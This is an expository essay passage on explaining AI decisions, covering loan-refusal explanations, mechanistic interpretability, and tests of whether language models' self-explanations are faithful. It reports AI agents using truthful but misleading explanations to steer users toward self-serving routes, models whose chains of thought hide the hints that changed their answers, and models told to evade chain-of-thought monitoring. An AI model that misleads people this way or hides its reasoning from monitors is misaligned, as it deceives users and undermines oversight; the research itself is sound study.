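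Researchers can build causal assumptions into a network so that it has to share some of the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin reply that the researchers have then supplied this structure rather than discovering it. They conclude that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but that even this suggestion needs some support from theory or experiment. Without that support, nobody could tell a serious hypothesis from a quirk of the data.

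### Three people ask about Ana's loan

Much of the work on explaining AI starts from the people who need the explanations. The computer scientist Tim Miller argued in 2019 that the field should learn from psychology and philosophy. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, summarize his findings:

- People expect an explanation to select some causes and leave out others.
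- They want to know why one thing happened rather than another.
- Probabilities don't interest them much.
- They explain things conversationally, and adapt what they say to what the listener believes.

Miller and colleagues had complained earlier that AI researchers build explanations for themselves, which they compared to "the inmates running the asylum".

In Ana's case, three people could ask about the same refusal with different contrast classes:

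- Ana asks why the bank refused her rather than lending to her. The answer is that she scored 3 and needed 3.3, and that another 37 days in her job would have been enough.
- A developer knows that people like Ana usually repay, and asks why the program gave her 3 rather than something higher. The answer is that the program multiplies, so a short time in a job drags down any income.
- A regulator asks why the bank refused Ana rather than a man with the same income and time in his job. The answer is that it would have refused him too, because the program doesn't use sex.

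The regulator may then ask why the bank refuses more women than men. Perhaps more of the women who apply have recently returned to work, so they have spent less time in their current jobs. Both answers can be true, and a bank that gave only the first would leave out something important.

An explanation that suits Ana could also do harm if the developer relied on it. A surgeon who earns $200,000 and started her job last week scores about 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, so the bank rejects her. Ana's surrogate gives the surgeon a score of about 17, which would have led the developer to expect an easy approval.

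*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) concludes that pragmatic theories of explanation suit AI better than non-pragmatic ones because of what users need. On a non-pragmatic theory, as the paper defines it, an explanation is the correct answer to a question, while on a pragmatic theory it is a *good* answer to give to an audience. The paper suggests that explaining AI would have little point if users didn't understand the result, but it also calls for a pragmatic theory that isn't subjective. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, also note that researchers increasingly treat explainability as something that varies with context, audience and purpose, not as a single property to measure and maximize. Because researchers from different fields may then mean different things by the word, Nyrup and Robinson propose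 a shared framework, which they develop for medical AI.

Páez goes further and proposes that the field should aim at understanding instead of explanation. He argues that an explanation in the traditional sense has to be true, and that nobody can obtain the true causal story for a black box. But people can understand things through representations that aren't literally true, such as a subway map that distorts the distances between stations. He thinks a surrogate should fit the black box closely enough, and that its users should know its limits and be able to follow it in the time they have.

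This is a sensible list, but Páez gives up on truth too quickly. Nobody can follow every step inside a large network, but anyone with access to it can change one input and see how the output changes. Páez says this isn't genuine counterfactual reasoning, because it supports only weak generalizations. That is a good reason not to generalize from Ana to the surgeon, but it doesn't make the claim about Ana's 37 days less true.

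A pragmatic account can still require an explanation to do more than satisfy its audience. Páez himself rejects van Fraassen's and Achinstein's theories because he thinks they lack objectivity. In Ana's case, the program determines the answer once the questioner has chosen the contrast.

### Persuasive explanations

People who know what makes an explanation appealing can also use this knowledge to deceive. Masters and colleagues tested this with 50 people recruited online. Participants saw maps showing several routes with their travel times and chose a route. Then a supposed AI agent recommended a route that served its own interests, typically a longer one, and participants chose again.

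The researchers wrote four kinds of explanation to exploit Miller's findings. The *exhaustive* agent gave a long, entirely truthful lecture on topics such as topography and traffic signals but no new information about the routes. The *contrastive* agent compared its route only with slower ones. The *statistical* agent discussed formulas for travel time, and the *sociable* agent flattered people about their discerning taste.

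Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their choice at least once. The exhaustive and contrastive agents each succeeded more than 43 per cent of the time, while the statistical and sociable agents succeeded only 15 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively. At the end, participants could choose an agent to install in their car. Twenty chose the exhaustive agent, 19 the contrastive, three the statistical and two the sociable, and six wanted none of them.

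For comparison, another agent made an equally self-interested recommendation without an explicit explanation, using a plain table that ranked the routes by speed. The agent changed people's minds 10.7 per cent of the time. This suggests that the more successful explanations accounted for much of the persuasive effect, but the table also made the fastest route easier to see, which may explain part of the difference. The study didn't ask participants how much they trusted the agents; the closest measure was their willingness to install one.

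Sullivan cites a more direct result from Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, who found in 2020 that misleading explanations of a black box could manipulate users' trust in it. Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can make users think they understand a program's logic when they don't, much like the *illusion of explanatory depth* people have about locks and zips.

Everything the exhaustive route agent told people was true, but none of it was connected with why the agent had recommended the route. Truth alone therefore doesn't prevent an explanation from misleading. The contrastive agent replaced the participants' contrast class with its own without saying so. They presumably wanted to know why they should take this route rather than the *fastest* one, but the agent compared it with the slow ones.

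Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that does this too. It tells an applicant how much more she would have to earn to get a loan, and deliberately doesn't mention that she would have got it if she were a man. Less deliberate cases are harder to judge. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) describes a grey area in which people know a method's limits and ignore or exploit them. A bank would be in this area if it knew that Ana's surrogate fails for surgeons and sent it to them anyway.

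### Requirements that don't depend on satisfaction

Some official standards already separate what the audience thinks of an explanation from whether it is right. *The Right to Explanation in AI* lists four principles from NIST, the American standards institute. An AI system should give reasons for its output, the recipient should understand them, they should accurately describe how the system reached the output, and the system's limits should be clear. Only the second principle depends on the recipient. *Evaluating Explainability*, to which the US Food and Drug Administration contributed, similarly proposes assessing explanations of medical images for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. A doctor may find an explanation plausible because it matches what she would have looked for, even if the program relied on something else.

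Accuracy is hard to check, though, because there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. Schuster and Boge's *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) therefore proposes testing for two kinds of consistency. First, a single method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Checking whether several methods with the same goal agree is worthwhile only after each has passed this first test. Popular methods often fail these tests. For example, many saliency maps look very similar for a trained network and for one with random weights, so they can't show what the network has learned.

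The condition that the methods share a goal is important because methods with different goals can give different numbers without contradicting each other. Ana's surrogate gives income a weight of 1 and time in the job a weight of 3. If SHAP compares her with someone who has no income and no job, it credits each input with 1.5 points, because adding either one alone leaves the score at zero and then adding the other brings it to 3. The weights describe the effects of small changes from where Ana is now, while SHAP explains why she scored 3 rather than 0. Even if the methods did agree, they might all be wrong, as Schuster and Boge accept.

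Whether or not Ana is satisfied, the bank's explanation for refusing her has to meet several requirements. It has to be true of the program, at least for her and people similar enough to her, and the bank has to say how similar they must be. Changing the inputs it mentions must change the program's decision, so a mere correlation with the decision isn't enough. It has to answer the question she asked, explaining why this happened rather than the alternative she had in mind. Any advice it gives her has to work in the world as well as in the program. And if the bank claims to know why she wouldn't repay, it needs evidence about borrowers.

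A printout of a neural network's calculations could meet the first two requirements and still be useless to Ana, so Páez is right that she must also be able to follow the explanation. But instead of asking whether she is happy with it, the bank could test her understanding by asking what would happen to her application if she left her job for one that paid $40,000. If she expects to get the loan, she hasn't understood why the bank refused her, even if the explanation seemed clear.

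## Explanations from inside neural networks

The bank's engineers can fit Ana's surrogate by altering her application and recording the scores, without examining the calculation in between. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* examine that calculation to learn how a network gets from its input to its output. They are looking for what philosophers of science call a *mechanism*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organized to produce a phenomenon. The ions and the membrane in Jon's lecture form a mechanism in this sense.

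A neural network's *neurons*, units that each hold one number, are hard to use in an explanation because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. This may be because networks have to represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activity that respond to something recognizable, such as an acronym. A *circuit* is a group of features and the connections through which they affect one another and the output. To test a proposed circuit, researchers change one part and check whether the rest responds as expected.

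### Tracing an acronym

A language model continues a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it added "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model couldn't simply have memorized the acronym.

Inside such a model, *attention* layers move information from one position in the text to another, and *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) process the information at each position. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, explained the output as follows:

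1. They trained a second network, called a *transcoder*, to reproduce the output of the MLPs, with a penalty for using many features at once. Their largest transcoder for this model has 10 million features, but only about a hundred are active at each position.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. This gave them a more readable *replacement model*.
3. For the text about the Analytics Group, they froze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. They also added an *error term*, which supplies whatever the transcoder's reconstruction misses.
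4. They calculated each feature's direct effect on later features and on the output, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection. The result is an *attribution graph*.
5. They pruned the graph to the parts that most affect the output.

In the acronym graph, three main paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then to a feature that promotes "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already there.

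Ameisen and colleagues describe several limits of their method. Without the error term, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on only 50 per cent of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the match would probably be better on easier text. Because they freeze attention, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, the word "National" hardly matters in the acronym graph, and they suspect that it works mainly through attention. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

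The error term makes the output exactly right for the chosen text, but the corrected model may still compute that output differently from the original. Ana's surrogate, x + 3y − 3, gives the newly hired surgeon about 17 points, while the bank's program gives her 0.4. If we subtract the difference of 16.66 as a fixed correction, the surrogate also gives her exactly 0.4. But the corrected surrogate still implies that another year in her job would add 3 points, when it would actually add 20 because the program multiplies her years by her income.

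Ameisen and colleagues compare their corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which fits a curve near one point and departs from it further away. The comparison is a little generous, because a Taylor approximation normally has the right slope at its starting point, and adding an error term doesn't ensure that. This makes the experiments on the original network very important. The researchers pushed its internal state in the direction of a feature and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph implied. They found the results "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations.

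### A description, an idealization or a fiction?

An attribution graph is false as a literal description of the network, because the network contains no transcoder. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, hold that any explanation of a model that people can understand must be reductive, and so "only approximately correct". But leaving something out is different from getting it wrong, and the graph does both.

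Pruning minor features from the graph is abstraction, because leaving them out needn't imply anything false about them. Freezing attention is idealization, because in the real network a change to one feature can alter what later layers attend to.

The error term is harder to classify. Strevens thinks that when physicists set the size of molecules to zero, they are indicating that size makes no difference. An error term with a large effect indicates that something does make a difference, but nobody has worked out what. It has no incoming connections in the graph, so its effect can't be traced back any further. Including the error term is an honest way to mark this gap, but it doesn't explain anything.

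The features look most like fictions, but they differ from Bohr's orbits because researchers calculate a feature's activity from the real state of the network. The feature's role may be fictional, since the original MLPs may not use that quantity at all. Researchers can investigate this by shifting the network's state in a feature's direction, which they could not do with an electron's imaginary orbit. If the output changes as predicted, it depends on that pattern of activity.

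An attribution graph is best regarded as an idealized model of one computation. Tests have confirmed some of the dependencies it shows, but others are untested. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

### The hope for one true algorithm

Engineers with access to a network already have a complete and true account of it, namely its weights and the rules for applying them. Realists about interpretability hope for more, because they think the network runs one particular algorithm that people could in principle discover and read.

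Williams and colleagues call a version of this hope the assumption of the "One True Decomposition". They find it in talk of "ground truth" features and of "carving neural networks at their joints". A method may find one broad feature or split it into several narrower ones, depending on the experimenters' choices. Researchers who assume that only one list of features is correct must conclude that at most one of these results is right.

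Williams and colleagues question the assumption because biologists study molecules, cells and whole organisms without treating any one level as the real one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers in a given context understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

This comparison supports less than it seems to. Accounts of a nerve cell and of its ion channels are compatible because the channels are parts of the cell. A feature for dogs and separate features for terriers and poodles might be compatible too. Two circuits with no parts in common are harder to reconcile if researchers present each as *the* cause of the same output.

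### Findings in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has similar problems. They propose running each method again on copies of the network with random weights, which have learned nothing. If B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

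p = (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1),

so 100 copies can give a value as low as about 0.01.

They tried this on *probes*, which are simple models that researchers train to read some property from a network's internal state. Each experiment used 100 random copies:

- *Sentiment.* The probes had to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative, from the language model BERT's internal state for 1,000 sentences. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies.
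- *Parts of speech.* Probes on BERT again beat a simple baseline, but only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- *Geography.* The probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model called Pythia-160m. Here the copies kept the model's learned word representations and randomized only the later processing. The word representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation, which fell to about 38 per cent after random processing. The real model's final layers did clearly better than that.

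A random network can score well because it still passes on information about which words it received. A review that contains "dreadful" is probably negative, and a probe can use that word to classify the review even if the network does nothing useful with it. The first experiment therefore shows that beating chance is poor evidence that BERT processes sentiment, though it doesn't show that BERT fails to do so.

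These experiments were on probes, not circuits. But Méloux and colleagues also cite Thomas Heap and others, who studied sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders, and found apparently interpretable features in random networks too. A feature that looks meaningful therefore needs further testing before anyone uses it to explain what a network has learned.

### Two circuits for one output

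A method can also find too many circuits that work. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose input is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1, so the output always equals the input.

Researchers often test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking that the output stays the same. In this network there are four possible circuits. The table shows their outputs when nobody interferes, and when someone forces A or B to be 1 although the input is 0:

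| Circuit | No interference | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real network | Same as input | 1 | 1 |
| A only | Same as input | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Same as input | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Same as input | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits pass the usual test, shown in the first column. The other two columns settle the choice between them, because only the circuit with both parts behaves like the network in all three columns. A preference for small circuits can't settle it, since A and B are equally small and play exactly the same role.

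The problem also appears outside this four-circuit example. Méloux and colleagues report that, in an earlier study led by Méloux, exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Many circuits remained even when the researchers kept only those that were both faithful and minimal. Random networks also had multiple explanations.

This evidence damages realism less than it may seem to, because the network with two copies does have one correct description at this level, and better experiments reveal it. Similarly, the bank program that multiplies and the one that adds logarithms produce identical scores, but an engineer could tell them apart by changing a number halfway through the calculation.

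In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish the candidate explanations. Some backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and when researchers disable an important component, others sometimes take over its function. A large network may still have a single algorithm, but these studies show that a researcher can't claim to have found it just because one circuit reproduces the output. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone can be a realist, but say that realists, too, need evidence that singles out one explanation.

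### Explanations for a stated task

Méloux and colleagues themselves take a pragmatic view. They treat an explanation as a surrogate model that should answer certain questions about the network, and they want researchers to state three things: the questions and how much each one counts, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure errors. The score of an explanation e is then

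L(e) = the average, over the questions, of the error in e's answers.

For example, suppose that the input to the small network is 0 half the time. We give half the weight to what the network does without interference, and a quarter each to what it does when someone forces A or B to be 1. The circuit with only A is wrong just when someone forces B to 1 and the input is 0, so its average error is ¼ × ½ = 0.125. The circuit with only B has the same average error, and the circuit with both has an average error of 0. If we considered only the network without interference, all three circuits would have an average error of 0.

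On this view, researchers choose questions to suit their purpose, but the network determines which answers are right. Lipton's account is similar, in that the questioner chooses a contrast and the causes determine the answer. A researcher could still abuse this freedom by choosing questions that suit her favourite circuit. Méloux and colleagues admit that their framework can't prevent this, but they want her to report which questions she chose. If several explanations tie, she should report all of them.

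A looser kind of pragmatism judges interpretability by its results on practical tasks. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) attribute a version of this view to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who recommend measuring progress by success on tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Joshi's group reply that such success is informative only if what produced it also matters outside the test. They warn that pragmatism without discipline "can become an excuse for vagueness", because people can cite success on easy tasks without asking whether it will generalize.

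To make claims more precise, they use a ladder of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- *Association.* From some internal activity, researchers can predict whether the model will refuse.
- *Intervention.* If they change this activity, the model refuses more or less often on the prompts they test.
- *Counterfactual.* On a particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

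Evidence for a weaker claim about a neural network doesn't establish a stronger one. For example, Joshi and colleagues cite a study of BERT by Yanai Elazar and others, who found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property didn't correlate with how much the model relied on that property. Even a successful intervention on refusal doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism for it, or that the same intervention will work on new kinds of prompt.

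Joshi and colleagues regard the third rung as very hard to reach. It seems easier to reach in a network than in medicine, though, because researchers can rerun a prompt with one change, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The researchers still have to say what they are holding fixed.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which may just be customary in the field, so it is better evidence of ambiguous writing than of false findings.

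### Does success under intervention require truth?

An explanation that correctly predicts what will happen when researchers change various parts of a network is right about what the output depends on, at least for changes of that kind. Woodward requires explanations to be true in this sense, but he allows them to be wrong about what the parts are. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that the evidence can identify structure without settling which entities exist. So a pragmatist who demands correct predictions under intervention still requires explanations to be true about what the output depends on, and would reject one that pleased everyone but got the interventions wrong.

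The requirement covers only the dependences that researchers test, which may not be the ones they want to explain. For example, researchers may reliably make a model refuse requests by pushing its internal state in some direction, even though the push works through a mechanism that the model doesn't otherwise use. In that case, the push causes refusals, but the direction doesn't explain why the model refused someone yesterday. Knowing that the push works may be enough for an engineer who wants more refusals, but explaining yesterday's refusal requires evidence about the mechanism the model used then.

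Interventions may also leave open what a feature represents. Suppose researchers call a feature "deception" and find that suppressing it makes a model's statements more accurate. They would have got the same result had they called it "feature 4,117". Joshi and colleagues ask whether such a feature is something the model represents or a useful fiction, and this experiment doesn't settle that question. The name adds to the explanation only if it leads to further correct predictions, for instance that the feature will be active when the model bluffs at poker but not when it makes an honest mistake.

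## Explanations by a model's own words, and by beliefs and roles

Asking a language model why it gave an answer takes much less work than tracing a circuit, and the model will nearly always offer a reason. This *self-explanation* is *plausible* if it convinces people or resembles the reasons a person would give, whether or not it is faithful to what the model computed. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that companies might make explanations less faithful by making them more appealing to users.

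Many models also write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer. People often read it as an explanation of the answer.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, adds two numbers. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

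- An approximate path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92.
- An exact path adds a final 6 to a final 9 and gets a sum that ends in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answered 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school.

The reply correctly explains why 36 + 59 *is* 95. But the researchers had asked how the model got 95, and the paths in the graph don't carry a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a different process, and nothing in its training made the description match the process.

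The two accounts predict different results if researchers interfere with the calculation. Suppose they made the exact path treat the final digits as 1 and 1, and left the approximate path alone. If the model used the school method, the ones would add up to 2 with nothing to carry, so the answer would be 82. If it used parallel paths, the approximate path would still give a number near 92 and the exact path would give a final digit of 2, so the answer would be 92.

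Lindsey and colleagues did a similar experiment on a citation in which the model had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the exact path matters, but it doesn't rule out the school method, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The case against the model's account therefore rests mainly on the graph. That is fairly good evidence, but the researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

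### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can also test a self-explanation without looking inside the model. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they generally gave other reasons for their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported similar behaviour in people in 1977. Shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

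Researchers at Anthropic extended the method to models that write long chains of thought, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
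4. Check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. It also depended on the hint:

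| What the hint claims | Answers that switched | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

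The exact rates are uncertain. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. A different way of judging the same chains of thought raised the overall average from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

The test also assumes that the hint caused every switch, although some may have happened by chance. Young also moved the hinted option to first place, and only 186 answers switched to it. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were accidental too, and the models were right not to attribute them to the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the remaining 464 would be about 50 per cent rather than 35.5, which still leaves about half of them unacknowledged.

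Users who read only the final answer may see even fewer of these acknowledgements. By a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler possibility is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences.

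*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models produce unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions with no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports it with different reasoning each time.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test does not distinguish incomplete explanations from inaccurate ones. A chain of thought may omit the hint even if everything it includes is accurate.

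Whether this defence works depends on which question the chain of thought is supposed to answer. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question, then switches to B when told that a professor prefers B. Its chain of thought discusses only chemistry. The chemistry was the same both times, so by Lipton's difference condition it can't explain why the model chose B *rather than C*, which is the contrast that the hint experiments test. It might still help explain why the model chose B rather than D, and leaving out the professor's preference is harmless for that question.

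Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for the same question and estimated the probability that at least one in a group would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and groups of 16, this probability approached 90 per cent for one small model but stayed below 50 per cent for two others. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that the models had been giving incomplete explanations. But the figure would be about 89 per cent even if each chain of thought had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, since

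1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A user normally gets one explanation, not 16.

In their other, more informative experiment, they gave a model the original question without the hint, along with the reasoning it had written when the hint was present. This made the hinted answer more likely, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so the reasoning helped cause the answer. But a text can cause an answer without describing how the answer came about. For example, a person who invents an excuse for eating more cake may be persuaded by it.

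### What an observer can predict

A self-explanation might also be useful because it helps people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models. A model might read a description of a patient, say whether the patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Other models acted as observers and predicted what it would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

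(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers were right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the score would be 0.06 / 0.20 = 30 per cent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations helped.

This doesn't show that the models were reporting anything private. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the score dropped by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Another model's explanation therefore provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues reasonably see the rest as evidence of self-knowledge.

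The researchers also used the method to find misleading explanations. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the self-explanations led all the observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let four men die by doing nothing or kill four women by swerving. It did nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so its first choice didn't depend on that principle alone.

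A model can also give a counterfactual explanation by editing the input so that its own answer should change. This is a good kind of self-explanation because anyone can check it by running the model on the edited input. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that larger models were much better at giving such explanations.

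The models in these studies had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, so the results may not carry over to models that do. A model's *monitorability* is roughly how well people can detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability is lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring.

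### Whether models can report their own states

An outsider's guess may be accurate, so accuracy doesn't show that a model is reporting something about itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspection:

- *Accuracy.* The report is correct.
- *Grounding.* The report depends on the state it describes, so that it would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a language model only because its training taught it to say so fails this condition.
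- *Internality.* The model doesn't infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers that it is in the state before it says so. A model pushed to say "love" might answer "I am thinking about love" just because that word came out.

Lindsey tested for this by injecting concepts into models. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity for text in capital letters and subtracted its activity for a control text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's state while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

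Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to explanation. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it didn't belong, and in its next turn the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. Introspection worked in a sense, because this answer was grounded, meaning it depended on an internal state, but the answer was a false explanation of how the word got there.

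Critics doubt that such experiments show introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined one test in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In another test, models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to the text, which suggests that they detected something odd without identifying its source.

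Other results are mixed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's hidden activity while keeping the text fixed, and found that the model's reports depended on the change. But in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that altered a model's behaviour. They could train the model to name the state without error, but without that training it hardly ever reported the state more often than in control conditions, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

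Even reliable introspection of this kind wouldn't be enough for a model to explain its answers. A model that detected a professor's opinion in its internal states would also have to determine whether that opinion had changed its answer.

### What it means to say that a model wants something

People also explain a model's behavior by saying what it wants or believes. Suppose a shop uses a language model as a sales assistant, and it nearly always recommends the $90 kettle over the $30 one. An employee says the model wants to sell the expensive one. Philosophers would interpret this remark in different ways, and each interpretation can be tested.

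Daniel Dennett would treat attributing beliefs and wants as a way to predict behaviour. In what he called the *intentional stance*, you assume that something is a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. For example, hardly anyone could follow a chess program's calculations, but anyone who knows chess can predict that it will take an undefended queen, because it "wants" to win.

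In the kettle example, the stance predicts that if the shop swaps the prices, the assistant will switch its recommendation. If it keeps recommending the same brand, the staff member was wrong about what it wants. She could save her explanation by adding that the assistant believes this brand earns the shop a bonus, so she needs to settle what it wants and believes before the test. Dennett also pointed out that you could credit a lectern with a desire to stay where it is, but you would learn nothing new about what it will do.

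Dennett thought beliefs and desires were real patterns in behaviour, not fictions. He held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts what something does, that thing really has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss that the stockbroker could have placed the same order with quite different movements. So an explanation from the intentional stance has to be right about counterfactual dependence, but it needn't describe any particular mechanism.

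Other philosophers, such as Jerry Fodor, take such talk literally. They think beliefs and desires are internal states that represent things and cause behaviour. If the assistant literally wants to sell the expensive kettle, something inside it represents that goal and drives its recommendations. Researchers should then be able to find this state and alter it to change what the assistant recommends. Finding only unconnected habits, such as one for kettles and another for toasters, would count against the literal explanation, even if the habits always favoured the expensive product. On this view, the right pattern of behaviour isn't enough. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up stored replies. We could predict much of what it said from the intentional stance, but Block denied that it had any intelligence.

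Some evidence supports saying that models literally plan. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began that line, and changing them affected which word came last, so it seems fair to say that the model planned the rhyme. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and planning a rhyme is very different from wanting to sell kettles.

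### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed another interpretation in *Role play with large language models* (2023). A language model learns from text by countless people, real and fictional, and can continue a conversation as many different characters. On their view, the shop's assistant is playing a character, perhaps a pushy salesman, and wanting to sell the expensive kettle is part of that role.

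This predicts that the assistant will recommend the cheaper kettle more often if its instructions describe a consumer adviser. In the salesman role, it should also do other things that pushy salesmen do in stories, such as telling customers that stocks are running low. If the preference stayed the same in every role and the assistant did none of these other things, the role would explain very little.

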